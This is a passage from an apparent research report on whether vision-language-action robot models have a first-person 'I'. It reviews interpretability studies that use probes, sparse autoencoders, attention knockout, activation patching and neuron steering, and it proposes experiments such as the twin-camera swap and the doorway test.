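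The model's text did not affect where the robot went. A navigation program drove the robot using its own map of the laboratory. When a person drove it along a similar path instead, the model's scores were much the same. The information used to locate and move the robot was therefore in the navigation program in one case and in the human driver in the other, but the model said "I" in both. It would presumably have used the first person just as readily if given a recording from another robot.

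### One model grading another

The scores are less reliable than their two decimal places suggest. Gemini 2.0 Flash both wrote the answers and graded them, using written criteria and with access to the correct answers. A model that grades its own answers may miss the same things it missed when writing them. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues give as an example of good motion perception an answer about small adjustments "to maintain balance", although a four-wheeled robot on a flat floor doesn't need to balance.

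The scoring criteria, which the thesis prints in full, also give credit for things other than accurate self-knowledge. To score 5 for identifying itself, the model had to name the Mecabot Pro, and in one sample answer at that score it identifies itself as the robot in the experiment. Neither fact is in the sensor readings. For size, three plausible dimensions for a mobile robot could earn a 4 despite large errors. Without the wheel data, the average size score rose from 3.14 to 3.98. The length estimate became much more accurate, but the height estimate went from 51% to 166% too large.

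The paper also fits a statistical model to the scores and concludes that the robot recognizes what it is before it understands its own movement. This is weak evidence of a causal order. According to the thesis, the published model was the best fit after extensive fitting, and the 657 answers aren't independent because each drew on a summary of the earlier ones. The detailed results come from a single run, which the thesis describes as representative of 141.

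A language model with a picture and some sensor readings can often work out that it is on a wheeled robot, but without the picture it can make serious mistakes. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues call this ability self-recognition and consider it a foundation for a minimal self. In this report's terms, it is a clear case of an inferred "I", because the model reached its conclusions from evidence that an observer could have had, and a separate system drove the robot.

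### Giving a robot its twin's camera

One proposed test is for VLAs that can still answer questions. Two identical robots, A and B, stand at identical tables. A's gripper is closed around a cup, while B's is open next to one. The tester replaces the images from both of A's cameras with B's but keeps A's joint readings. A's network then produces one action chunk and answers the question "Is your gripper open or closed?" The tester records the chunk without sending it to the motors, which prevents a collision and keeps new images from revealing what the arm did.

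In ReViP's experiment with a similar conflict, π0 usually carried on as if it were holding the cup. If a talking robot's controller did the same and the robot's "I" were connected, the robot should say that its gripper is closed. A robot that inferred its state from the picture should say that its gripper is open, even while its arm prepares to carry the cup to the shelf.

To compare words and movement, the tester needs to know how strongly each depends on the pictures. Let *a*(B, A) be one number from the action chunk, such as the planned upward movement, when the pictures come from B and the joint readings from A. The movement's dependence on the pictures is

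*m* = (*a*(B, A) − *a*(A, A)) / (*a*(B, B) − *a*(A, A))

If *m* is 0, the movement follows the joint readings, and if it is 1, the movement follows the pictures. For example, if the arm rises 4 cm with all its inputs from A, sinks 2 cm with all its inputs from B, and rises 3 cm with the mixed inputs, then *m* is (3 − 4) / (−2 − 4), or about 0.17, so the movement mostly follows the joint readings. The tester can calculate the same quantity for the words, *w*, by replacing *a* with the log odds that the model answers "closed" instead of "open".

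A single match between *m* and *w* could be a coincidence. The test is informative when the tester repeats it at many points in a task, because controllers seem to rely on joint readings at some moments and on vision at others. If the "I" is connected, *w* should rise and fall with *m*.

The tester can then add a sentence to the question, such as "These pictures come from your twin." A sensible observer would stop trusting the pictures and use the joint readings. The controller might not react to the sentence at all. This gives the three hypotheses clearly different predictions:

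| | With the twin's pictures | After the sentence about the twin |
|---|---|---|
| **Connected "I"** | *w* rises and falls with *m* | *w* changes only if *m* does |
| **Inferred "I"** | *w* stays with the source an observer would trust, usually the pictures, whatever *m* does | *w* moves towards the joint readings, even if *m* stays the same |
| **Unconnected "I"** | The answer is the same with all inputs from A as with all inputs from B, so *w* has no defined value | Any change comes from the wording |

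The test needs three controls. First, the tester should also ask whether the gripper *in the picture* is open. The answer should always depend on the pictures, and if it always matches the model's answer about its own gripper, the model may not be distinguishing the two questions. Second, the tester should make the opposite swap, combining A's pictures with B's joint readings. Third, the tester should repeat the test with old pictures from A that show its gripper open. These should have the same effect as current pictures from B. If they don't, the model may be responding to some difference between the two tables.

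The robot's design limits what the test can reveal. In a model with π0's mask, joint readings can't affect the words, so *w* must be 1 whenever the answer changes with the pictures. Such a model could still have a connection through sight, but this test would miss it whenever the arm followed its joint readings. In a model like π0.5, both joint readings and pictures can affect the words, so *w* can vary.

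A close match between *w* and *m* could also arise if two separate parts of the network had each learned to give less weight to blurred pictures. The tester can make this explanation less likely by keeping the picture quality constant and comparing moments that differ only in the stage of the task. Ruling it out would require changing the network's internal state directly.

### Telling robot 2 that it is blocking the door

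The second proposal adapts Perry's supermarket example to test how first-person information affects action. Two identical mobile robots are in a room, and robot 2 is standing in the doorway. Both receive an image from a ceiling camera in which the robots are labeled 1 and 2. Robot 2's own cameras face a blank wall, so they don't show where it is, and its prompt doesn't include its number. Like Perry on his first lap, robot 2 can detect a problem without identifying itself as the cause.

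The tester sends one of two messages, "Robot 2 is blocking the door" or "You are blocking the door." After recording what the robot says and does, the tester restarts the trial with "You are robot 2" added to the prompt and sends the same message again. A robot that fits Perry's pattern would move out of the way both times if the message says "you", but only the second time if it says "robot 2".

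A VLA might well fail this test by moving in all four cases. Every command in its training recordings was meant for the robot in the recording, so it may have learned to act on any sentence it receives, whoever it is about. To control for this, the tester can send robot 2 the sentence "Robot 1 is blocking the door" after robot 2 has learned its number. If robot 2 moves anyway, its earlier movements are not evidence that it applied the information to itself. The tester should also check that the robot responds to statements at all, since "you are blocking the door" only implies a request, and a model trained on commands may need "move away from the door".

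The three hypotheses differ most in what happens after the robot learns its number. Just before the robot moves, the tester asks it where the door is from its position. With a connected "I", learning its number should change the robot's answer and movement together, and if it sets off in the wrong direction, its answer should contain the same mistake. With an inferred "I", the robot can combine "I am robot 2" with the message and the picture to say "I'm blocking the door", but its movement may not change, or may be wrong in a way that its answer isn't. With an unconnected "I", the robot may reply "Sorry, I'll move" to any complaint that contains "you", and learning its number should not change how it talks about the door.

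The tester can also give a robot the wrong number. Suppose robot 1 has plenty of space around it, while robot 2 is blocking a door on the other side of the room. If the tester tells robot 1 that it is robot 2, and robot 1 relies on the prompt, it will apologize for blocking the door. Turning robot 1's cameras towards the open floor would then make its own view conflict with what the prompt implies. The tester can see whether the robot relies on the same source for what it says and how it moves.

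This test is better at showing whether information about "me" guides the robot's behaviour than at distinguishing a connected "I" from an inferred one, because a planner that reasons well and passes its conclusions to a controller could produce Perry's pattern perfectly. The twin-camera test is more useful for making that distinction because it compares how much the same evidence affects the robot's speech and its movement.

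Sceptics about the first person would also ask for a version without any "I" or "you". The doorway could contain a crate instead of a robot, and the message could be "Crate 7 is blocking the door. Move it." The robot shouldn't know which of two crates to push until it learns which one is number 7. If learning a crate's number changes the robot's behaviour in the same way as learning its own number, Cappelen and Dever could reasonably say that the robot has solved an ordinary problem of matching a name to a thing.

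## Whether one internal state serves both speech and movement

The twin-camera test can't show whether one state produces both a robot's words and its movement or two separate parts of the network have learned to respond in the same way. The sixth and last check distinguishes these possibilities by changing the network's internal activity while keeping the images, joint readings and prompt the same, and measuring whether the planned movement and the answer change together.

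Researchers developed the methods for this on language models and have since applied them to VLAs. The main experiments in the studies described here measured movements, task success or what a simple formula could extract from the network, but not first-person words. They still show what each method can do on a robot model and how it can mislead.

### Quantities that a probe can read

As a VLA runs, each layer holds a list of numbers for every token, and these lists make up the network's activity. A probe uses a simple formula to read a quantity from them, such as the height of the gripper:

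height = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the activity, *w* contains a weight for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. Researchers fit *w* and *b* to some recordings and test them on others. They score the predictions with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions only as accurate as always giving the average.

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, probed OpenVLA-OFT on a simulated task in which an arm puts two mugs on two plates. Using 788 moments, they could read the mugs' current heights with an *R*² of about 0.96 and their horizontal positions with 0.58 to 0.87. At 404 of these moments they also tried out 32 action chunks in the simulator, and fitted a probe whose weights depend on the chunk:

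predicted position = λ(*x*) · γ(*u*)

λ(*x*) is the activity in situation *x*, and γ(*u*) contains the weights for chunk *u*. The part of this probe that predicts how far a chunk will move the mugs reached an *R*² of 0.90 to 0.98. Much of that comes from the chunk itself, since a simpler probe that gave each chunk the same effect in every situation already reached 0.80 to 0.95.

The researchers then tested whether the information a probe can read from the model's internal activity affects its movements. At each of 20 new moments, they shifted the activity along a chosen direction, then by the same amount in the opposite direction, and compared the heights the gripper would reach. The table gives the median difference.

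| Direction of the push | Difference in gripper height |
|---|---|
| **Calculated with the simulator, as a reference** | +9.5 mm |
| **Chunk-dependent probe, adjusted for how the model's action module reads the activity** | +9.8 mm |
| **The same probe without the adjustment** | +0.4 mm |
| **Ordinary probe for current height** | −4.2 mm |
| **Random** | +0.6 mm |

Jeong and colleagues conclude that being able to read a quantity from the activity does not mean one can control it. The activity contains much information that no movement depends on. For example, a probe could probably read the colour of the table from it. Even if the controller uses the gripper's height, the activity may contain that height in several forms, and the probe may have found a different form from the one the action module uses.

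The push was meant to raise the gripper but lowered it by 4.2 mm, which is not clearly a failure for a test of self-location. If the model uses its estimate of the hand's height, overestimating that height should make it move the hand lower to reach the same mug. The ordinary probes for other quantities gave mixed results, and the push came at the last layer, where the network has little computation left to correct anything. The result is a reason to run the test at an earlier layer, where the robot's words could also depend on the change.

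### Finding features without choosing them first

A probe can only find a quantity that someone has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder looks for recurring patterns in the activity without labels. It rewrites each list of numbers as a sum of patterns from a large collection:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

The *d*s are patterns called features, and the *f*s measure how strongly each feature is active. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) allowed only 64 features to be active at a time. They trained more than 520 of these autoencoders on five VLAs and identified 79 concepts about motion, objects and space.

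To test whether an autoencoder's features preserve what a robot needs, researchers replaced π0.5's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction while the robot worked. When they averaged the activity over the 50 steps of an action chunk, the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the reconstruction accounted for more than 95% of the variation, the usual measure of its quality. Averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing, which the robot's movement depends on.

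Removing one feature at a time can mislead in the opposite way. It had no effect in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations, which Grant and colleagues attribute to concepts being spread over several features. If a tester removed one "gripper" feature and the robot still described its gripper correctly, the description could depend on the remaining features.

### Cutting a path in a trained network

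Attention knockout sets chosen attention weights to zero in a trained network. In May 2026, *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues) used it on π0.5 and OpenVLA. The study stopped the tokens that produce movements from attending to the images or to the text, or stopped images and text from attending to each other. The table shows success rates over 200 attempts on each of the four parts of LIBERO. LIBERO-10 contains the longest tasks.

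| What the researchers blocked | π0.5, LIBERO-10 | π0.5, other parts | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | OpenVLA, other parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 93.5% | 96.0–99.5% | 58.0% | 74.0–75.5% |
| **Movement to images** | 0% | 0–4.0% | 1.0% | 16.0–44.0% |
| **Movement to text** | 39.0% | 96.5–99.0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Images and text to each other** | 0% | 11.5–77.0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Both of the last two** | 71.5% | 10.5–70.5% | 0% | 0% |

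π0.5 has to attend to the images while it produces a movement, but on most tasks it can do without the text at that stage. OpenVLA fails completely without the text. This doesn't show that it follows instructions, because the blocked text includes the fixed wording of its prompt.

The 71.5% in the last row is the most surprising result, because π0.5 did much better on LIBERO-10 with both paths blocked than with either one blocked alone. Text tokens that had received no information from the images apparently disrupted the controller, which recovered once it could no longer attend to them. A knockout can therefore cause a failure by giving the network input unlike anything in its training, as well as by removing information it needs. Shi and colleagues warn that the failures show only what is necessary under this intervention. If a robot stopped answering questions about its arm after a knockout,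 the cause might be the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of information about the arm.

Hiding the gripper in the camera images made π0.5 perform much worse, while hiding the rest of the arm did far less damage. A visual estimate of the gripper's position is therefore a good place to start looking for an internal state that first-person words and movement might share.

### Copying activity from one run to another

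In activation patching, researchers run a model twice, on inputs that differ in one respect, and copy part of the activity from one run into the other. The October 2026 study *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* used this on the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. For example, it changed "the left plate" to "the right plate" and then restored the original activity at a single layer:

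effect = error(changed instruction, one layer restored) − error(changed instruction)

The error measures how far the model's prediction is from the recorded demonstration. If restoring a layer greatly reduces the error, that layer has information about which plate the instruction meant.

Across 10,000 recorded moments, the study changed the instruction in five ways. It substituted synonyms, more general words, opposite directions, or objects not in the scene, or it removed the instruction. Reversing the direction had the largest estimated effects in the early layers of both models. Naming an absent object had little effect, and in GR00T N1.7 the effect was about as small as that of a synonym. The direction words in these instructions identify an object, so the result doesn't show how either model represents the position of its own hand.

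Most of these estimates come from attribution patching, which uses gradients to predict the effect of patching without doing it layer by layer. When the researchers compared it with actual patching on some of the layers, the two sets of results correlated at 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 for π0.5. For direction words in π0.5, the estimated and measured effects had opposite signs. Tests of how a robot model represents "I" should therefore use actual patching.

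In GR00T N1.7, direction words strongly affected the predicted movement but barely changed the overall structure of the model's internal activity. A state that locates the arm could be just as hard to notice, so testers shouldn't judge its importance by how much of the activity it accounts for.

Grant and colleagues copied activity on a much larger scale. They recorded activity at two layers of π0.5's action expert during one task, then used it to overwrite the activity at those layers throughout a different task. The arm followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. They repeated this on a real arm with two tasks, stacking blocks and putting a soft toy in a bowl. The arm carried out the recorded task instead of the requested one in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Random changes of the same size had this effect in 1 of 48 runs. When the researchers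 moved the object from the recorded task by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still reached for the object's old position in all 50 runs.

The researchers infer that π0.5 has learned movements tied to fixed places in the workspace. The robots' failures when objects move support this, but the copying experiment is weaker evidence than its 99.6% result makes it seem. The researchers overwrote the activity in layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer expert. If the numbering starts at zero, these are the last two layers, which leaves the current scene almost no way to influence the movement. The arm would then repeat the recorded path whatever the activity represented. A test of "I" needs a small change, made early enough for the rest of the network to respond to it.

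### Arms that neglect their instructions

An early workshop version of the study by Grant and colleagues covered more than 25,000 episodes with π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT and ACT, a small controller without language. They concluded that "vision completely dominates language". A probe could identify the type of prompt with 99.3% accuracy, yet robots with an empty prompt succeeded about as often as robots with the correct one. This would be another case of information that a probe can read but the robot doesn't use.

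The current version covers six models and more than 420,000 episodes, and makes a weaker claim. With an empty prompt, π0.5's success rate fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on tasks where the scene gives strong clues about the goal, and from 92.6% to 5.8% where the same scene allows several goals. The instruction therefore matters when the image doesn't make the task clear. But π0.5 doesn't seem to process the instruction's full meaning, since when prompted not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts.

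Shi and colleagues found that naming a different object in the instruction often failed to redirect the arm. *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026) removed half of the language layers from OpenVLA-OFT and trained the remaining network further. Its success rate on LIBERO rose from 95.0% to 98.3%, and a version with only two language layers still matched the original. The paper suggests that current benchmarks require little language understanding.

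A robot that ignores instructions could still describe its arm from the same internal state that moves it. Ignoring instructions is still a bad sign, because if a robot can do well in training with two layers of language processing, training does little to preserve its ability to talk about anything, including itself.

### Neurons for "slow"

Steering pushes the activity in a chosen direction while the robot works. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, chose the direction by its connection with words. Part of each transformer layer adds up fixed lists of numbers, each multiplied by the activation of one neuron:

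output = *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + *f*₃*v*₃ + …

Each list *v* makes some words in the model's vocabulary more likely. The researchers picked neurons whose lists made words such as "slow" and "calm", or "fast" and "quickly", more likely, and held those neurons' activations at a high value.

In simulation, steering OpenVLA with "fast" neurons moved the gripper 27.73% further on average than steering it with "slow" ones, across ten tasks with ten runs of each task per setting. The effect varied widely between settings, from −0.09 to 1.42 standard deviations. On a real arm running π0-FAST, which outputs movements as tokens, activating six "low" neurons produced the lowest movements and activating six "slow" neurons produced the smallest steps, over ten runs each. Activating the "high" neurons, the "fast" neurons or six random neurons made little difference. The training recordings for this arm contained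 unlabelled low, high, slow and fast movements, so steering may have selected among movements the model had already learned.

Of the results described here, the one from Häon and colleagues comes closest to showing a shared state for words and movement, because they chose neurons by the words they promote and then found an effect on the arm. But they didn't have the robot describe its movement. Even if "I'm moving slowly" had become more likely, the neurons might simply make the word "slow" more likely in any sentence. Asking the robot about a passing car would test this. If that answer also changed to "slow", the neurons would be affecting the robot's vocabulary rather than its report about its own arm.

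### Moving the gripper only in the network's estimate

To combine these methods, a tester would find the activity that encodes the gripper's position, shift that activity, and measure both the planned movement and the answer to "Where is your gripper?" No known published study has done this.

The tester first records many scenes in which the positions of the gripper and the cup vary independently, so that a probe can't read one from the other. The scenes should also vary in how far the task has progressed, because a controller can use a position reading to track its place in a memorized movement. Suppose the gripper is 30 cm to the left of the robot's midline and the cup is 20 cm to the left. These numbers, like all the others in this example, are invented. The correct movement is

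cup − gripper = 20 − 30 = −10

or 10 cm to the right. The tester then shifts the activity along the probe's weights:

*h*(new) = *h* + (5 / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

The probe now gives 35 cm instead of 30 cm. A controller that uses this estimate should plan a movement of 20 − 35 = −15 cm, which is 5 cm further to the right than before. If the robot's words depend on the same estimate, it should say that its gripper is 35 cm to the left. The movement and the answer change in opposite directions because the controller subtracts the estimate, including its 5 cm error, while the answer states it directly.

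If the movement doesn't change, the tester has probably found a readable quantity that the controller doesn't use, and has to try other directions or layers. The tester should choose the direction by its effect on movement alone and only then test the words, on new scenes. If the tester instead tried hundreds of directions and kept the one that changed both, the result would likely be a coincidence.

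In a model like π0.5, the tester also has to shift the backbone's activity during both the run that writes text and the run that produces movement. But the backbone may hold little information about the robot's physical state to shift. Grant and colleagues found that probes recovered the physical state much better from SmolVLA's action expert (a score of 0.58) than from its backbone (0.13), even though SmolVLA's joint readings enter through the backbone.

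In the invented results below, the tester shifts the estimate by 5 cm to the left in 200 scenes. A second robot with a gripper that looks the same is in view. Numbers are average changes in centimetres, where positive means left and negative means right.

| | Connected "I" | Inferred "I" | Unconnected "I" | Shared visual feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Planned movement** | −4.5 | −4.5 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
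| **Answer about its own gripper** | +4.0 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +4.0 |
| **Answer about the other robot's gripper** | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +3.8 |
| **Answer about its own gripper after the real gripper has moved 5 cm left** | +4.8 | +4.7 | +0.1 | +4.8 |

The shift alone can't distinguish an inferred "I" from an unconnected one, because the answer stays the same in both cases. The test in the last row can, because it moves the gripper and takes new pictures. The robot will then update its answer only if it infers its position rather than relying on patterns in text.

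The tester also needs to repeat the test with many random directions, each changing the activity by the same amount. If these moved the answer by 3 cm on average, the 4.0 in the first column would mean little, because almost any disturbance would have a similar effect.

A further control puts the question in the third person. Suppose the robot is the one nearer the window, but its prompt doesn't include this fact. The tester asks, "Where is the gripper of the robot nearer the window?" If the answer stays at 30 cm while the answer to "Where is *your* gripper?" changes to 35 cm, the word "your" gives access that the description doesn't to the state that moves the arm. If both answers change to 35 cm, the pronoun adds nothing to the description, as sceptics about the first person would expect.

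Some controllers may represent only the gap between the gripper and the cup. For these, the tester would change the represented gap from −10 to −15 and ask the model how far the cup is from the gripper.

### When the shared state is only about the picture

The last column of the table describes the result that is easiest to mistake for a connected "I". A network could have a feature that represents where grippers are in the camera image, whoever they belong to. If the controller used it to guide the arm and the part that produces text used it to answer questions, shifting the feature would change both, even though it doesn't represent which gripper is the robot's own. If the feature covers both grippers, the shift would also change the answer about the second robot, which would expose the mistake. But the network might have a separate feature for each part of the image. Shifting the one for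 the left half would then affect only the gripper on the left, and if that happened to be the robot's own, the answer about the second robot would stay the same.

To test whether a direction in the model's activations represents the robot's own gripper or only one half of the image, the tester can change which arm the model controls. Two identical arms stand side by side in front of a fixed camera. The model receives joint readings from the left arm and sends commands to it in one set of runs, and does the same with the right arm in the other. The tester finds the direction in the first set and applies it in the second, with both arms in the same postures. If the direction represents the left half of the image, it will still change answers about the left arm. If it represents the robot's own gripper, it should now change the right arm's movement and the answer about that arm. The test works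 only if the model has learned to control either arm from that camera view.

A shift of the whole scene is easier to detect. If the tester accidentally alters the network's estimate of the camera's position, the cup and the gripper will both seem 5 cm further left. The gap is still 25 − 35 = −10, so the planned movement should stay the same while the answers about both positions change. The tester can therefore catch the mistake by asking where the cup is.

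### When the model can no longer answer

Many VLAs would fail this test simply because robot training has damaged their ability to answer questions. Shi and colleagues point out that a model may answer badly because it has lost the output format rather than the information about where things are. The tester can partly avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to two fixed answers, such as "left" and "right", instead of waiting for a complete sentence.

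A better solution is to use a model whose training preserved its language ability, such as the anchored model that Dalal and colleagues built. If none is available, the tester can retrain the damaged model on questions about other things, such as toy cars and people's hands, and ask about the robot's own gripper only in the test. Retraining it on questions about the gripper would spoil the experiment, because the correct answers could teach the model the connection that the tester is looking for.

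Adding an output module that turns a robot model's internal activity into sentences would not settle whether one state serves both speech and movement. If the module learned to produce "my gripper is on the left" from the state that moves the arm, it would be a probe that outputs sentences. It would show that the gripper's position can be read from that state, which an ordinary probe can show more simply, but the word "my" would come from whoever wrote the module's training examples.
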